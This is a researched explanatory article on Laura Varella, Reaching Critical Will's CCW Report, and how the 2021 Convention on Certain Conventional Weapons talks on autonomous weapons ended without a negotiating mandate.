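# Laura Varella and the CCW Report on the 2021 autonomous weapons talks

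## Laura Varella, the CCW Report and the forum it covered

Laura Varella works on disarmament at Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist peace organisation. She writes for its CCW Report, a bulletin on meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that restricts certain weapons. In 2021 the states party to the treaty spent 20 formal meeting days on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In December they held a Review Conference, which did not agree to negotiate a treaty on these weapons. The thirteen editions of the CCW Report on that year's meetings make up its ninth volume, and Varella wrote for at least two of them.

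### Varella at Reaching Critical Will

Reaching Critical Will's *Staff* page lists Varella as Coordinator, while a page from its parent body, WILPF, *Advancing Peace through Feminist Activism for Disarmament and Demilitarisation*, lists her as Programme Associate. She supports WILPF's research and advocacy, and monitors and reports on multilateral disarmament meetings. Before that she was a consultant to the programme, mainly on a project about explosive weapons in populated areas. Her background is in human rights law. She worked with non-governmental organisations in Brazil, and has a law degree from the State University of São Paulo and a master's in international law from the Graduate Institute in Geneva. Neither page dates her move from consultant to staff, so her post in 2021 is unclear.

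Varella's known signed work from that year is on the subject of the consultancy, explosive weapons in populated areas. *Multilateral regulation of inhumane weapons and other conventional weapons of humanitarian concern*, by Davis and Maletta in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites two articles titled "Use of explosive weapons in populated areas". Varella signed the first alone, in no. 10 of 14 December, and the second with Ray Acheson, the director of Reaching Critical Will, in no. 11 of 15 December. No 2021 article on autonomous weapons signed by Varella has been found. The thirteen editions may contain more of her work than the yearbook cites, but there is at present no basis for crediting her with any view on autonomous weapons published that year.

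Varella's name is easier to find in later publications. Varella and Acheson (2023) covered the annual meeting of the CCW's parties in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*. Varella covered the next meeting alone in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024), and she wrote her own editorials in 2025 and 2026.

### The convention and its working group

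The CCW is a framework treaty, with its rules on particular weapons set out in five protocols. These cover subjects including landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war, and the parties can extend the treaty to a new weapon by adopting another protocol. At the end of 2021 it had 125 parties, which diplomats call high contracting parties. They meet every year, and about every five years they hold a Review Conference to review the treaty and decide on future work.

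The protocols can be narrow. Protocol III prohibits the use of air-dropped incendiary weapons in civilian areas but permits ground-launched ones under certain circumstances. It also excludes white phosphorus munitions because their primary purpose is to make smoke or to signal, although they burn people in the same way. The CCW decides by consensus, so any party can block a proposal to close these gaps. At the 2021 Review Conference, Ireland proposed only informal consultations on Protocol III during 2022. Ireland and eleven other states supported work on the protocol, but Davis and Maletta record that Russia and Cuba blocked the proposal.

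Autonomous weapons have been on the CCW's agenda since 2014, according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, another section of the same yearbook. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the talks. Despite its name, it is open to all the parties, and most of its speakers are diplomats. Its first mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations" on what the CCW calls lethal autonomous weapons systems. In 2019 the parties widened the mandate, asking the group also to "clarify, consider, and develop" aspects of a "normative and operational framework" over the next two years and to report to the Review Conference. Such a framework could be a treaty, a political declaration or a list of good practices, which is probably why everyone could accept the phrase. Acheson (2021), in *The imperative of preventing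 autonomous violence*, called it a "rather strained agreement" and wrote that it had disappointed most activists and many diplomats.

Also in 2019, the parties adopted 11 guiding principles on these weapons. The first two affirm that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, applies fully to the weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding, but they became a reference point in 2021 because Israel, Russia and the United States repeatedly brought up the value of what the group had already agreed. Acheson (2021), in *Convergence against killer robots*, called them "the very minimum" that could count as an international standard.

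Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium chaired the formal sessions of 2021 in Geneva. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists three: 3–13 August (nine working days), 24 September–1 October (six) and 2–8 December (five). An earlier exchange at the end of June was online and informal because Russia had for a year refused to accept any formal meeting that was not fully in person.

Under its 2019 mandate, the group could at most produce recommendations. A negotiating mandate would have had it draft a legally binding instrument, and Acheson (2021), in *Good faith and ambition need apply*, expected that such work could begin in 2022. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* explains that the result would have been an additional protocol to the CCW, like those on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, with obligations for the states that chose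 to join it. Agreement to negotiate would not have guaranteed a protocol, because the finished text would also have needed consensus. But states would have been debating what the rules should be instead of whether to write them. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), published just before the December meetings, described the alternatives as agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a protocol or leaving the CCW to negotiate elsewhere.

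### How an edition comes together

Reaching Critical Will monitored all of these meetings. On its page for the talks, *2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, it invites readers to join a mailing list to receive the CCW Report during the meetings. Editions open with a signed editorial, followed by more detailed articles on particular topics. In no. 3, for example, Acheson lists the states that wanted a treaty and refers readers to a separate report on "possible options" for the rest. Acheson's editorial in no. 12, *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (2021), summarizes the debate on the draft mandate and leaves the specifics to an article inside.

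| No. | Date (2021) | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 July | Informal online consultations, 28 June–2 July |
| 2 | 2 August | Preview of the August GGE session |
| 3 | 8 August | August GGE session, first week |
| 4 | 14 August | August GGE session, second week |
| 5 | 10 September | Preparatory committee for the Review Conference, 6–8 September |
| 6 | 23 September | Eve of the September–October GGE session |
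| 7 | 4 October | September–October GGE session |
| 8 | 4 December | December GGE session, first two days |
| 9 | Between 4 and 14 December | Probably the rest of the December GGE session |
| 10 | 14 December | Review Conference, general exchange of views |
| 11 | 15 December | Review Conference, draft final declaration |
| 12 | 16 December | Review Conference, draft GGE mandate |
| 13 | 17 December | Review Conference, last day |

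The publisher's list of meetings, *2021 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, gives 5 July as the end date of the June consultations. The table instead uses the date in Acheson's editorial, which was written after the consultations.

The CCW Report came out more often as the year went on. One edition covered the June consultations, eleven days after they closed. In August there was an edition at the end of each week, and from the second day of the Review Conference there was one every day. No. 11 describes the reading of the draft final declaration that Wednesday and is dated the same day. An article written this quickly records the text as it stood that evening, sometimes before the argument was over. When no. 11 went out, the disputed passages were still in square brackets, which usually mean that some delegations want words removed and others have not agreed. The chair of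 the committee was planning to meet the delegations concerned that night.

The reporters also depended on access to the meetings. Before the August session, Moyes (2021) warned in *Drawing bold moral lines against autonomy in weapon systems* that limits on numbers in the room threatened to keep civil society out. Acheson (2021) noted in *Disrupting denialism* that the group spent most of that session's last day in informal discussions without a webcast. In December, delegations worked out the draft mandate behind closed doors. Where observers could follow the drafting, though, the bulletin covers the negotiations over texts, which the publisher's other records leave out. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*, for example, collects speeches from the general exchanges of views.

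Acheson signed at least ten of the thirteen editorials. Richard Moyes, who signed no. 2, wrote for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The opinions in each editorial are those of the person who signed it, and Varella's work on the topic articles does not make her responsible for them.

### Varella's two articles on explosive weapons

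Varella's two articles are about the ordinary bombs, shells and rockets that armies use in towns and cities. The concern is greatest when these weapons have a large blast radius, are inaccurate or spread many munitions over a wide area. Davis and Maletta cite a monitoring study that drew on English-language media and counted 357,370 people killed or injured by explosive weapons between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 73 per cent were civilians, and in populated areas the civilian share was 91 per cent.

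Efforts to deal with this inside the CCW had failed for years, so Ireland began a separate process, open to any interested state, to write a political declaration that would commit its supporters without legally binding them. Ireland held online consultations in March 2021, and Reaching Critical Will reported on those too. So when the subject came up at the Review Conference in December, states were already discussing it elsewhere, and Varella had probably worked on it for some time.

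Varella's article in no. 10 covers the general exchange of views on 13 and 14 December, when delegations make prepared statements. Davis and Maletta cite it for the finding that nine delegations raised the use of explosive weapons in populated areas. This is a modest finding, a count that anyone with the statements could repeat.

The second article deals with the next stage. The preamble of the draft final declaration referred to "explosive weapons". Russia objected because there had never been consensus on addressing them within the CCW, as Acheson reports in the editorial of the same edition, *Bracketing human suffering and gender diversity* (2021). Davis and Maletta write that the reference was removed at Russia's insistence, with the support of Cuba and Romania, and they cite the final declaration and the article by Varella and Acheson. They most likely took the states' names from the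 article, since the declaration shows only that the words are missing, and the editorial mentions Russia and "a small group of supporters" without listing them. Nine delegations had raised the subject, but one objection would have been enough to keep the reference out, even though the preamble created no obligations.

Something similar happened that day to a paragraph from Panama on the perspectives of women, men, girls and boys and on women's part in decision-making. Russia offered a weaker wording about the "balanced involvement of women and men" in meetings, and Panama accepted it. A few hours later Russia called for the whole paragraph to be deleted. Ireland had to ask the chair whether Russia was now opposing its own proposal, and Acheson writes that it was.

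### A campaigner's bulletin as a record

Reaching Critical Will does not present itself as neutral. It began in 1999 as a way to involve activists in the UN's work on nuclear disarmament, and according to Reaching Critical Will's *Who we are*, its staff have sat on the steering committee of the campaign now called Stop Killer Robots. Reaching Critical Will's *December 2021 E-News* (2021) said that the programme's reporting, policy work and advocacy had together "helped to mobilise many governments" in favour of a treaty. Its editorials also argued for a treaty. In *Advancing work against weapons at the CCW Review Conference*, published on the conference's second day, Acheson (2021) told the parties what they "must this week" agree to, beginning with negotiations on a legally binding instrument.

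In August, Moyes set out the campaign's demands: a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control (real control over the use of force), a ban on those that would target people, and duties to keep all others under such control. Acheson went further in no. 1, calling for autonomous weapons to be prohibited "outright" and arguing that a ban on those aimed at people was essential but not enough.

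Researchers still use the bulletin as a record. Davis and Maletta cite the no. 13 editorial as opinion, listing it among criticisms of the conference, but they rely on the topic articles for facts such as which states supported work on Protocol III. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, a joint publication of Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, bases its account of state positions on the UN's audio recordings and partly on no. 7 of the CCW Report. Human Rights Watch helped to found Stop Killer Robots, so its trust in a fellow member carries less weight than that of SIPRI, a research institute outside the campaign. Neither organization was checking the bulletin's accuracy when it cited it. Readers can use the UN recordings to check what delegations said in formal session, but not what they said in the informal talks.

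## How the reports set out state positions from June to October 2021

The 2021 talks started from written proposals that states had sent to the Chair in the spring. Delegates discussed these for a few hours a day in online consultations at the end of June. The consultations were informal because of Russia's objections, which went back to September 2020. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia stayed away from a part-online session that month and then insisted that the session had "no official status". The parties did not agree on dates for 2021 until April of that year. Reaching Critical Will's *Meeting of the GGE on LAWS* (2021), a calendar entry, gives COVID-19 restrictions as the reason for postponing the formal session. Both explanations are probably right, because the restrictions made a full in-person meeting difficult and Russia would not accept any other format.

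Everyone in the talks accepted that international humanitarian law (IHL) applied to autonomous weapons, but they disagreed about whether it was enough. Nos. 1 to 4, 6 and 7 of the CCW Report cover this disagreement up to the start of October. Bruun covers the same meetings in the SIPRI yearbook, relying mainly on UN recordings and the papers that states submitted, so readers can compare the two accounts.

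### The Chair's paper

On Friday 6 August, halfway through the August session, Ambassador Pecsteen circulated a text for the group to work on, titled as draft elements of possible consensus recommendations. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* also lists a second version of 9 August, a revision of 20 September and an ethics addendum of 29 September. Pecsteen gathered proposals on how to characterise the weapons, how IHL applies to them, what part people must play in their use, who is accountable for violations, and how states should review new weapons.

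In no. 4, Acheson called the discussion of the paper useful and wrote that a handful of states would have preferred a report repeating the 2019 guiding principles. A statement from 9 August, published by the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2021), supports this, as it mentions delegations that had asked the previous Friday to base the discussion on those principles. Because India regards weapon reviews as a national matter, it later objected that the passage on them was too prescriptive.

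Campaigners, by contrast, wanted the paper to go further. In *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, Moyes (2021) criticised it for not clearly calling for a legal response and for leaving out a ban on systems that target people. Moyes still thought the paper was a very positive move because it centred the debate on a combination of prohibitions and regulations.

### Which weapons the rules would cover

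India, Israel and Russia wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the CCW's term for these weapons. Most delegations wanted the group to look at all autonomous weapons, since a system can violate IHL without killing anyone. Moyes saw the insistence on the full official phrase, "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", as one of several techniques for breaking up the discussion. Chile thought the group could leave characteristics until negotiations began.

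Drawing the line between weapons to ban and weapons to regulate was harder. In June France suggested separating fully autonomous systems from partially autonomous ones. According to Acheson in no. 1, fully autonomous systems were basically weapons that would operate with no human interaction, or that other autonomous machines might build. France would prohibit these and generally permit everything else, with regulation for some systems. Pecsteen took up a joint French and German version of this proposal, and his paper rejected systems "designed to operate outside any framework of human command and control".

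Moyes argued that almost nothing fits this description. Somebody has to switch a weapon on, and if that counts as bringing it under command, the ban covers only systems that act before anyone has decided to use them. An army could still deploy a weapon whose users did not understand its behaviour, as long as the weapon had a place in the chain of command. Moyes proposed testing instead whether users can understand how the system works, whether it works reliably, and whether they can limit where and for how long it operates. A commander needs to know these things to judge an attack in advance. Several delegations also doubted that rules could depend on levels of autonomy.

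Russia wanted the group to discuss only fully autonomous systems. If the group had also adopted the narrow definition, very little of what armies were using or developing would have remained on the agenda.

### Human judgement and human control

IHL forbids attacks on civilians and attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. Austria, Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held that applying these rules requires value judgements that people cannot delegate to machines. Human Rights Watch (2021) gives the example of a soldier trying to surrender, who is no longer a lawful target. Recognising the attempt may depend on tone of voice, body language or knowledge of the local culture.

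France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, and that giving some tasks to machines might improve compliance. Their reading of the law's wording was sound. Brazil, Chile and Mexico also observed that existing law does not contain the concept of meaningful human control, but they saw this as a reason to write a treaty.

Portugal suggested a compendium of the IHL rules that apply to these weapons, which would not rule out a later treaty. Several opponents of a treaty took up the idea as a way forward. Austria answered that academics and civil society had already done this work, and the Philippines called the proposal a "distraction".

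The group also argued about whether to require human "control", "judgement" or merely "involvement". Most delegations preferred "human control", as they had for some time. By Human Rights Watch's count, at least 30 of the 46 states that spoke at the September 2020 session used the term, and at least 16 of those referred to "meaningful human control". Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that kept "human control" out of the agreed language in 2021. The choice probably matters because control suggests some power over the weapon during an attack, while a commander might exercise judgement only beforehand.

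Russia accepted human control, however advanced the weapon, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. It rejected the concept of "meaningful human control", arguing that it had no general relevance to law and could politicise the talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) records that delegations were still disputing the wording four years later, when the phrase under debate was "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

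### Bias and the targeting of people

Pecsteen's paper noted that algorithms rely on data sets that can perpetuate or amplify social biases, including racial and gender bias, which has implications for compliance with the law. A system might mistake civilians from one group for combatants more often than those from another. Acheson names thirteen states that supported the passage. India, Russia and the United States opposed it, arguing mainly that the group lacked information and needed more discussion. India added that correct programming could remove any bias. Australia, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom were more cautious, suggesting that bias might be a concern in some circumstances but needed more study. Palestine asked whether the states waiting for studies would stop developing the weapons in the meantime.

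Acheson presents both the objections and the hedging as "denialism", a strategy of delay. Bruun reports more briefly, and in a cooler tone, that states such as Russia and the United States thought it premature to include bias but accepted it as a possible subject for later. The bulletin is the better record of this dispute because it names ten doubters and separates the outright opponents from the cautious, although its commentary then treats the two groups alike.

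The proposal to ban weapons that target people divided the states differently. In no. 3, Acheson lists nine states, the ICRC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots as wanting to prohibit any system that uses target profiles for human beings. A target profile is a set of sensor data, such as heat, weight or sound, that represents a type of target. The ICRC argued that death by algorithm is dehumanising. Article 36, the British disarmament group that Moyes directs, argued that these systems could workably be distinguished from others because the CCW's landmine rules already separate anti-personnel mines from other mines, although the two can function in much the same way.

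France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned whether such limits were legally feasible, presumably because combatants are lawful targets under IHL, so a ban on attacking them with one class of weapon would need a basis outside the existing rules. Switzerland is also on Acheson's August list of states calling for a treaty, so the treaty's supporters disagreed among themselves on this point.

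### For and against a treaty

That list has 23 states on it, as well as the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc consisting mostly of developing countries. The most organised supporters were a new cross-regional group, formed in 2021 by Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Palestine joined next, followed by Nigeria, and Guatemala and Kazakhstan brought the group to 13 members by the end of the year. When it had ten members, it called for a new CCW protocol prohibiting fully autonomous weapons, as well as autonomous weapons that are aimed at people or are too unpredictable or too hard to explain or oversee. Argentina and ten other members later put this into treaty language in *Draft Protocol VI* (2022).

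In May 2021, the ICRC recommended binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, prohibit the use of any autonomous weapon against people, and regulate the rest. At an Austrian conference in mid-September, New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, warned that delay could create a political economy in which powerful military and commercial interests depended on these technologies (Acheson, 2021, *Constraining militarism and controlling weapons*). Acheson adds that the governments concerned would then resist rules even more.

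The opponents thought that autonomy could make war less dangerous for civilians. The fullest statement of this view is the Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts*, a working paper of 27 September 2021. Russia argues that operators make errors because of their mental or physical state, that machines can reduce unintended attacks on civilians, and that autonomy lets a weapon operate in fast-changing combat while remaining selective and accurate. Russia therefore saw no reason to put existing systems in a special category for restriction, and it feared that hasty decisions would hold back civilian robotics and AI. Its list of human weaknesses includes the operator's "ethical, religious or moral values". Human Rights Watch, by contrast, treats human compassion as a restraint on killing, and it is hard to see how any technical improvement could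 settle that disagreement.

Russia concluded that existing law was sufficient and opposed both a treaty and a moratorium, though it would accept a non-binding manual or compendium. It conceded that limits on a system's tasks, targets, duration and area of use could make the system more predictable and promote compliance with the law. These limits are close to what Moyes was asking for, but Russia did not want an international instrument to require them.

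The United States shared much of the humanitarian argument. It told the group on 1 October that autonomous weapons could in some cases improve ethical standards, through their accuracy and the protection they offer in combat. But it was more willing than Russia to draft a new text. Bruun, citing a statement from December 2021, reports that the United States made great efforts that year to promote a code of conduct.

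States such as France and Germany took a position between these two and the treaty's supporters. They wanted a political outcome with some new obligations, though not legal ones. France said the task was to find the right way to use autonomy, so as to reduce harm to civilians.

In no. 1, Acheson answered the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons by saying that governments which cared about civilians would stop using explosive weapons in populated areas and stop selling arms into conflicts. This may be fair about their motives, but it leaves open whether a more accurate weapon would kill fewer people. Acheson gives a better reply in no. 4, pointing out that the same governments called the risks unknowable because the weapons did not yet exist, but were certain of the benefits.

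By then, lethal autonomous weapons may already have existed. A UN Security Council report had stated that such weapons attacked fighters in Libya in 2020, although Sauer (2021), a long-standing participant in the CCW debate, noted that some of the facts remained unclear. Acheson's objection only partly applies to Russia's paper, because the paper attributes the benefits to highly autonomous systems that already exist, but it gives no cases or figures.

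Acheson and Bruun both list China among the supporters of negotiations in August, but Human Rights Watch's review of the September–October session puts it among the states with no clear position on whether existing IHL is adequate. A year earlier, China had called for a legally binding instrument containing regulations and suggested as a model the CCW protocol that banned blinding lasers in advance. These accounts are compatible, since a state can ask for a treaty without explaining what is wrong with the present law. The listing is good evidence that China supported negotiations, but it does not show which weapons China would have agreed to give up, or that it wanted the same treaty as Austria or the cross-regional group.

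### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

States that disagreed about a treaty were increasingly proposing rules with the same structure, which Moyes, in no. 2, identified as the most striking feature of the June consultations. Many of the papers proposed what became known as a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and impose duties of control for the others. Some states wanted these rules in a treaty and others in a document on best practices, but they could at least discuss the same boundaries.

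Bruun also finds growing support for the approach, and writes that consensus seemed to emerge on two points. The first was that regulation should depend on how a weapon is used rather than on its level of autonomy. The United States and South Korea agreed on this with Austria, Ireland and Palestine, which left the French and German categories with little support. The second was that states should prohibit weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. Using such a weapon would be unlawful anyway, so a government could accept the prohibition without giving up anything it thought it was entitled to have. The group did not agree on proposals to go further and ban weapons that were "inherently unpredictable" or that people could not use with meaningful human control.

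### A majority and a handful

The editorials divide the states into two groups. No. 1 names Australia, France, India, Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United States "and a few others" as supporters of autonomous weapons who want as few limits on them as possible. It also uses the phrase "heavily militarised countries". No. 3 contrasts the "concerned majority" with the most "militarily active" states, and no. 6 refers to a "handful of governments" preventing progress. Varella (2024) used a similar division in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*.

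Moyes, who shared the campaign's aims, sorted the states into three groups in September, and Bruun's account also has more than two positions.

| State | Acheson, nos. 1 and 3 | Moyes, September | Bruun |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Wants few limits, but co-wrote a framework proposal | Accepts prohibitions and duties, but not yet in law | Warns against premature regulation |
| United States | Wants few limits | Outside the two-tier structure | Promotes a code of conduct and would regulate by use |
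| Russia | Wants few limits | Outside the two-tier structure | Opposes new rules, but would accept a manual |
| China | Calls for a treaty | Not placed | Calls for a treaty |
| Switzerland | Calls for a treaty | Not placed | Doubts that a ban on targeting people is feasible |

The editorials are right about the main division. Bruun also says that the states warning against premature regulation included many major military powers, and names ten of them: Australia, France, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The consensus rule allowed any one of these states to block a treaty that most speakers wanted.

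But military strength does not predict a state's position very well. China, a major military power, was on the other side. Canada's foreign minister had instructions to pursue a ban, yet according to no. 1, Canada seemed to be aligning itself with the countries developing the weapons. Canada also co-wrote a working paper with Australia, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which UNODA lists among the year's documents.

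According to the bulletin, France complained in August that the Russian delegation asked for more information while opposing any new mechanism to supply it. For the next session, France and Germany proposed a panel of experts. A political declaration might have satisfied France, while Russia still thought it premature to discuss rules of conduct, a difference that is lost when states are sorted only into the two camps.

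The size of the majority is also less certain than the editorials suggest. Human Rights Watch's review of the September–October session found that most of the states expressing a view wanted new law. It counted at least 20 such states, out of 125 parties, plus the Non-Aligned Movement. Bruun's list of supporters is longer, partly because it includes the Non-Aligned Movement and all 55 members of the African Union as blocs. India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement but opposed a treaty, so a bloc's statement does not reliably show each member's position. The count is now firmer. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 76 states favour moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its membership.

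## How the December 2021 meetings ended without a negotiating mandate

The states that wanted a treaty had two chances in December to start negotiations. The GGE met from 2 to 8 December to finish its report, in which it could recommend a new mandate. The Review Conference, which met from 13 to 17 December, could then adopt that mandate or a different one. The group's 2019 mandate was running out, so the talks would probably have lapsed if the parties had agreed on nothing.

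### The Chair's November draft

Ambassador Pecsteen circulated a draft report on 22 November. In it, he described the year's discussions and proposed that the Review Conference adopt a political declaration, based on his August paper, to record the progress so far. He also proposed that the conference give the GGE a new mandate for 2022. According to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), the draft endorsed a two-tier structure and would have had the new group "negotiate an instrument".

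Acheson describes the proposal similarly in no. 8. Bruun puts it less strongly, as a mandate to work towards adopting an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". Bruun's footnote dates this wording to November but links to the second revision of the draft, which Reaching Critical Will dates to 7 December. Pecsteen may have softened the proposal during the session, or Bruun may be paraphrasing it.

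None of these accounts of the draft contains the words "legally binding". Diplomats use "instrument" for treaties but also for non-binding documents, such as the manual that Russia was willing to accept. Even the Chair's draft therefore fell short of what supporters of a treaty wanted. In no. 8, Acheson urged the parties to go further and adopt a mandate for a legally binding instrument.

### The objections

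The group read through the draft. Pecsteen issued revisions on 6 and 7 December and a final version on 8 December. After the first two days, Acheson reported that most delegations had shown "significant flexibility". The Philippines invited the remaining few to work for a constructive outcome.

India, Turkey and the United States argued on the opening day that the political declaration was premature and too far-reaching. They wanted to base it on language everyone had already accepted, such as the 2019 guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico replied that a declaration repeating those principles would not reflect the progress of the previous few years. Several states, including Switzerland, wanted the declaration to be only a step towards something more. Bruun nevertheless describes Switzerland as not supporting a legally binding instrument, although it was on Acheson's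 August list.

Most of the group supported a broader mandate but disagreed about where it should lead. Brazil, Chile and Mexico, the cross-regional group (then 11 states) and the African Group wanted authority to negotiate a legally binding instrument. Other states said the mandate should not prejudge the outcome, and the United States was still making this point on the last day. These states worried that the word "instrument" implied a treaty.

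Russia rejected the Chair's proposal entirely and asked the parties to renew the 2019 mandate. Diplomats call this a roll-over, and India also spoke in favour of it. A roll-over suited Russia's view that existing law was sufficient, because the group could keep discussing a framework without having to draft one. Palestine pointed out that many of the states calling the CCW the only appropriate forum also refused to negotiate there.

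On 8 December Pecsteen appealed unsuccessfully for "constructive ambiguity", meaning wording loose enough for each side to read in its own way. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* has 100 entries for that day. The most active were Russia, with 15, and the United Kingdom, with ten. The last ten entries come under a separate heading, "On procedural report", so by then the group had probably given up on the substance and was deciding what a bare account of its meetings could include.

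### What the GGE adopted

The group adopted a report but made no recommendation about a future mandate. Bruun quotes one of the few paragraphs that everyone accepted, in which the group recorded that it had considered proposals on how to reflect its deliberations, "but no consensus was reached". Pecsteen turned the sections meant for the political declaration into a Chairperson's summary, which became annex III. According to UNODA's *Developments and trends, 2021*, the group "agreed only on annexing" the Chair's draft conclusions and recommendations to its report.

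The group did submit a report, although Russia and other opponents had blocked agreement on its conclusions. UNODA lists the report among the year's official documents as CCW/GGE.1/2021/3, and Reaching Critical Will records that Pecsteen spoke on its submission when the Review Conference opened. The Arms Control Association's account, in which the opponents blocked the group from submitting a report at all, is therefore wrong as it stands.

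Whether the group proposed a mandate is similarly confusing. Pecsteen proposed one in his draft, but the group left it out of the report it adopted. Vincent Boulanin, who wrote on autonomous weapons in the next SIPRI yearbook, says that the Review Conference had little to build on "except a proposal for a new GGE mandate", which delegations had mostly negotiated informally, behind closed doors. Bruun also treats the proposal as the product of informal consultations, after the group had failed to make a recommendation, so the two SIPRI accounts are compatible.

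The change from conclusions to a summary was a major setback for the treaty's supporters, because states can hold one another to conclusions they have all accepted, whereas Pecsteen issued the summary under his sole responsibility. At the Review Conference, Russia objected even to references to the summary, according to Acheson in no. 12.

Accounts of who was responsible also vary. Stop Killer Robots names the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia, while Boulanin names Russia, India and Cuba. Bruun reports that many delegations considered Russia's opposition a significant obstacle. The lists probably differ because these states objected to different things. The United States objected to language pointing towards a treaty, while Russia opposed almost any new text. Without Russia, the group might have agreed on more of the declaration, but the United States would still have stood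 in the way of a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Cuba's position is harder to classify. Boulanin says it opposed most of the draft, but Bruun lists it among the states that had recommended a legally binding instrument. During the Review Conference, Cuba also warned that failure to act would lead to a future like the one the world faces with nuclear weapons. Its objections therefore cannot have come simply from hostility to a treaty.

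### The Review Conference

Ambassador Yann Hwang of France presided over the conference. On the first day, Stop Killer Robots and Amnesty International gave him a petition in which more than 17,000 people called for negotiations. In the general exchange of views, New Zealand said the CCW could not be a forum that starts discussions on the most pressing issues but cannot conclude them. Acheson reports in no. 10 that Panama complained of a minority more focused on its arms race than on diplomacy.

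Some campaigners had already lowered their expectations. Article 36's *CCW Review Conference will provide a foundation for negotiations regardless of outcome* (2021), published that week, argued that building a collective voice for a treaty was "more important than the actual outcome of the meeting".

The conference assigned autonomous weapons to Main Committee II, while Main Committee I worked on the rest of the final declaration. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists three versions of Main Committee II's report, dated 14, 16 and 17 December. The committee heard general statements on the Tuesday, and its chair then held informal consultations. When it resumed on Thursday afternoon, delegations had a compromise text for both the declaration and the mandate. They had worked it out in private, so observers could not see who had conceded what.

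In no. 12 Acheson prints the draft mandate in full. Varella's known articles in the December editions do not deal with it.

### The wording of the mandate

The central instruction to the GGE was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". UNODA's account of the final decision has the same words, so they remained in the text through the last day. The table compares them with the 2019 mandate, Pecsteen's draft as quoted by Stop Killer Robots, and the mandate Human Rights Watch had asked the conference to adopt.

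| | 2019 mandate | Pecsteen's draft | Adopted mandate | Human Rights Watch's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | "clarify, consider, and develop" | "negotiate" | "consider" and "elaborate" | "negotiate" |
| Object | Aspects of a "normative and operational framework" | "an instrument" | "proposals", "possible measures" and "other options" | "a new CCW protocol" |
| Legal form | Open | Open | Open | Binding |

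A group with a mandate to negotiate has to work towards an agreed text, while a group with a mandate to "consider proposals" can stop after hearing each state present its paper. "Elaborate" is a stronger word, and UN bodies have used it in mandates for drafting treaties. But this group's mandate was to elaborate "possible measures", which could mean a protocol, a code of conduct or a manual.

The CCW already worked by consensus, but the words "by consensus" made it explicit that the group could not produce measures by majority. They may also have been a safeguard against another text issued on the Chair's own authority.

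The treaty's supporters gained most from the next phrase, under which the group would take into account "the example of existing protocols within the Convention". Those protocols are legally binding. The drafters balanced this with "other options related to the normative and operational framework", language carried over from 2019. The mandate therefore allowed states to propose either a protocol or a code of conduct.

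The group was also to build on the "recommendations and conclusions" in its earlier reports. These include the 2019 guiding principles. On a strict reading, they do not include Pecsteen's summary, which is annexed to one of the reports, because the group never agreed to its contents. The group was also to bring in legal, military and technological expertise. The drafters did not mention ethics, to which Pecsteen had devoted an addendum in September.

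Opinions differ on how much had changed. In the British foreign ministry (FCDO)'s *Disarmament blog* (2022), the UK's disarmament ambassador saw a shift from discussing principles to considering proposals and elaborating measures, and thought the mandate challenged all sides "to put their ideas on the table". Boulanin considers the new mandate mainly a roll-over of the old one with minor adjustments, and the Arms Control Association cites experts who saw no mandate for substantive work on a binding measure.

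The ambassador was right about the proposals, as states submitted ten in writing in 2022, including a draft protocol. But states did not have to negotiate on any of them, and that year's group again failed to agree on substantive conclusions. Boulanin more accurately described what the mandate required, although the mandate's wording was broader than Russia had first wanted.

### Why states accepted it

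Acheson reported in no. 12 that nearly all the delegations that spoke on Thursday afternoon regretted the text's lack of ambition. Austria said that the failure to make progress on substance that year "speaks volumes". Some had argued that only a broad mandate could accommodate the different views, but Austria saw a severe danger of protracted discussion. It found the idea that something is better than nothing "not very convincing on this issue".

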